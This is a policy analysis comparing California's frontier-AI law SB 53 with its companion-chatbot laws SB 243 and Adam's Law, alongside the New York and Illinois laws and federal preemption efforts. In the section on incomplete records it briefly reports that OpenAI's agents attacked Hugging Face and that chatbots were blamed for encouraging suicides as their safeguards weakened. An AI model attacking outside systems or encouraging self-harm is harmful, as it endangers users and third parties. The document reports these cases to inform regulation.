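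Some campaigners still treat the two subjects as separate fields. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a LessWrong post, Moses (2026) listed groups that focus on extreme risks and actively work on California policy, and deliberately left out child-safety groups. The list named only Encode and Fathom, though Moses assumed there were more. Moses also cites an estimate that only 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in the state. If that is roughly right, frontier-safety campaigners have much to gain from allies in child safety.

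A joint bill would also have united the opponents of each law. Companion-app companies with no reason to care about SB 53 would have lobbied against the joint bill. Anthropic backed SB 53, but it might have been less willing to support a bill that also regulated companion chatbots, because the general-purpose chatbot it sells may count as one.

Separate laws can also advance at different speeds. SB 53 and SB 243 both lost their audit requirements in September 2025. A year later, Adam's Law introduced audits for chatbots that children use. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only American law on companion chatbots to require both a comprehensive assessment of risks to children and independent child-safety audits. SB 53 still has no audit requirement. If one statute had covered both subjects, child-safety audits might have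 had to wait for agreement on frontier audits, though the popularity of child safety might also have helped frontier audits pass.

### The frontier laws in New York and Illinois

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that follow it closely. All three laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations, reserve their heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue, and define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the shared template has effectively become a national standard, because the companies it covers operate nationwide.

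| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Recipient of incident reports | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly |
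| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

If an incident falls under all three states' laws, New York and Illinois could learn of it 12 days before California. The 48-hour deadline that California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 would put California first.

Illinois also avoided one of SB 53's weaknesses. Developers there must report to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General, as a lawmaker explains in Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). The Attorney General, who enforces the law, will therefore get the reports directly. California could add the same requirement to SB 53 without changing SB 243.

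Neither New York nor Illinois combined catastrophic risk and chatbot safety in a single bill. New York passed its companion-chatbot law separately in 2025. It requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, but no yearly count of referrals. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* describes SB 315 as one of eight bills in an AI package. California similarly passed SB 53 and SB 243 as separate bills in the same 2025 session.

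The three state frontier laws focus on the most severe harms, while the EU's AI Act also covers everyday uses of AI, such as hiring, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* therefore seems to go too far in describing the state laws as an intentionally coordinated set that moves American regulation toward something comparable to the EU law. Even together, the three laws would not require a report about a chatbot that encouraged one teenager to kill himself.

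New York's legislature originally included an audit requirement in the RAISE Act. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the requirement disappeared after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence. Illinois kept its audits despite heavy lobbying, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for reporting in general, and it applies to chatbots too because lawmakers will probably struggle to predict how people will use them in five years.

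### Whether one law could survive without the other

With separate laws, one might survive if a court struck down the other or Congress overrode it with a federal law. This argument became more important in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order called for national standards and told the US attorney general to set up an "AI Litigation Task Force" to challenge state laws, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026).

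The order does not itself preempt any state law. Preemption would take further action by an agency or a court, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Trump also told White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws, but not to propose preempting state child-safety protections. This exception seems to favor SB 243 over SB 53.

But the exception applies only to the proposal for Congress and does not stop the task force from challenging a child-safety law in court. In August 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting Elon Musk's company xAI in a lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude images of real people (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). The Minnesota law protects adults as well as children, so this was not a direct attack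 on child safety, but it shows that the administration will oppose some state laws against present harms.

SB 243 may also fit the exception less well from January 2027. Adam's Law moves SB 243's main rules for minors into a new chapter, and most of what remains, including the crisis referral and the yearly count, applies to users of every age. A federal official could reasonably call Adam's Law a child-safety law and SB 243 a general AI law.

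The exception protects SB 53 less because the law deals with frontier developers. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national standard that would preempt state rules. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, writes that the administration defended the framework by attacking "woke" state laws, including Colorado's AI law and the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act is now so similar to SB 53 that an objection to one would usually apply to the other. But much of the federal effort has targeted other kinds of laws. In July, Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described a federal proposal that specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

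A bipartisan draft bill from two members of the House of Representatives would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would probably cover SB 53 but not SB 243, because SB 243 regulates companies that offer chatbots to the public, whether or not they developed the model.

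A well-drafted law combining both duties could keep its chatbot rules even if a federal ban displaced its frontier rules. Federal law normally displaces only the state rules that conflict with it, and California courts can remove an invalid part of a statute if the rest can stand on its own.

Separate laws would help more in politics than in court. Members of Congress who want to spare child-safety laws can easily recognize Adam's Law, but they might overlook a few child-safety sections in a long statute about frontier models. But separate laws wouldn't protect California from a penalty on the whole state. Trump's order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws the administration considers onerous, and one such law could be enough for a state to lose that money.

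In mid-November 2026, Congress still had not agreed on a federal AI framework. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that any such framework must preempt state law because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written after the midterm elections, says the obstacle is that many new members want strong regulation, while Trump prefers light regulation and can veto their bills. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Newsom wants Congress to model its framework on California's proposals.

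Courts could still act sooner. The consulting firm KPMG (2026) warned in August that the administration might challenge some state AI laws, and said it was unclear whether letting developers follow federal rules instead would reduce the risk. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's experience can provide evidence for federal policy. If Congress preempted SB 53 in 2027, there would not yet be much of that evidence.

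### Incomplete records and overlapping duties

One argument for combining the reporting duties is that one company, and even one model, can cause both kinds of harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and families have blamed OpenAI's chatbot for suicides. Both kinds of failure could have the same cause. A model whose safeguards weaken during long conversations might encourage a lonely user's suicide and help another user plan a chemical attack. An official who saw many cases of a model encouraging suicide might ask the developer whether it could also help with such an attack.

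SB 53's findings support this reasoning. They state, in a sentence not limited to catastrophes, that incident reporting allows "monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). According to the summary in *California Reframes AI Regulations*, Newsom's working group also wanted mandatory reporting to keep minor problems from growing into major ones.

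Combining the reports that the two laws now require would help little, because SB 243's count of crisis notices doesn't show how often a chatbot's safeguards failed. A shared recipient or format would be much more useful if lawmakers first required chatbot operators to report serious failures.

The record is also split between states. From 2027, a frontier developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York and Illinois, and none of them will automatically receive the others' reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. If three states can share reports without a common statute, two offices in one state government should be able to do the same, at least for reports SB 53 lets Cal OES pass on.

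Definitions in separate laws could also drift apart over time, but a single statute doesn't prevent inconsistency. SB 53 contains two different definitions of "critical safety incident", one for reporting and one for whistleblowers. Meanwhile, three states wrote nearly identical frontier laws, and Adam's Law borrows SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. Careful drafting seems to matter more than the number of statutes. If California widens its definition of an incident or lowers its computing threshold, New York and Illinois would have to decide whether to keep their laws aligned with it.

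Companies, including TechNet, have complained about overlapping duties, but mainly between SB 243 and Adam's Law. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and three other business groups urged lawmakers to learn from SB 243 before going further. The groups wrote that SB 243 would not take effect until July 2027, but only its reporting duty starts then. Waiting for the first referral counts would not have taught lawmakers much about how to protect children, since the counts don't separate children from adults.

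The overlap is still a fair complaint. A company may have to keep two crisis protocols and two sets of records for the same conversation. The July version of Adam's Law also added its duties to those in other laws, so a company that complied with one law could still break the other. Lawmakers could solve this by combining the two chatbot laws. The overlap is a weak reason to merge either one with SB 53, which requires different information about different events.

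### Whether the two concerns compete for attention

People who fear that attention to catastrophic risks distracts from present harms might prefer separate laws, so that each subject gets its own hearings and office. Others might worry that separate laws would force the two concerns to compete. The best direct evidence suggests that attention to one does not reduce ordinary people's concern about the other.

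*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, discussed its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe raised their concern about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

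This is fairly strong evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, another LessWrong post, cites it to support a broader claim that people who worry about one danger of AI usually worry about others too. But the experiments measured what people said after reading headlines, which can't show how legislators divide a limited number of hearings and a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, contrasts these results with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. It treats the effects on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

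State legislatures don't seem to have neglected present harms to focus on catastrophic risks, given how many more chatbot laws they passed in 2026. In California the evidence is mixed. Lawmakers passed Adam's Law while Newsom was preparing to strengthen SB 53, but his 2026–27 budget proposed ten positions for SB 53, while SB 243 came with no money for the Office of Suicide Prevention. Some of that difference is reasonable, because posting a yearly count is much less work than investigating a frontier developer. But it still suggests that a single office might assign its best staff to rare emergencies and treat chatbot reports as paperwork.

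Public opinion gives advocates of frontier rules a reason to join the two subjects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure for AI regulation. They report that concern rises when messages focus on closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Some of them work for organizations that run public campaigns, which gives them practical experience but also a stake in the answer. If they are right, a bill that began with suicides linked to chatbots might win more public support than one about catastrophic risk alone. Critics could fairly object if lawmakers used children's deaths mainly to pass rules about something else.

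Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported in June that the White House and Congress were discussing limits on some state AI laws in exchange for support on child online safety legislation. They had no agreement or bill text at that point. Such a deal could give children new federal protections but deprive California of incident reports from frontier developers.
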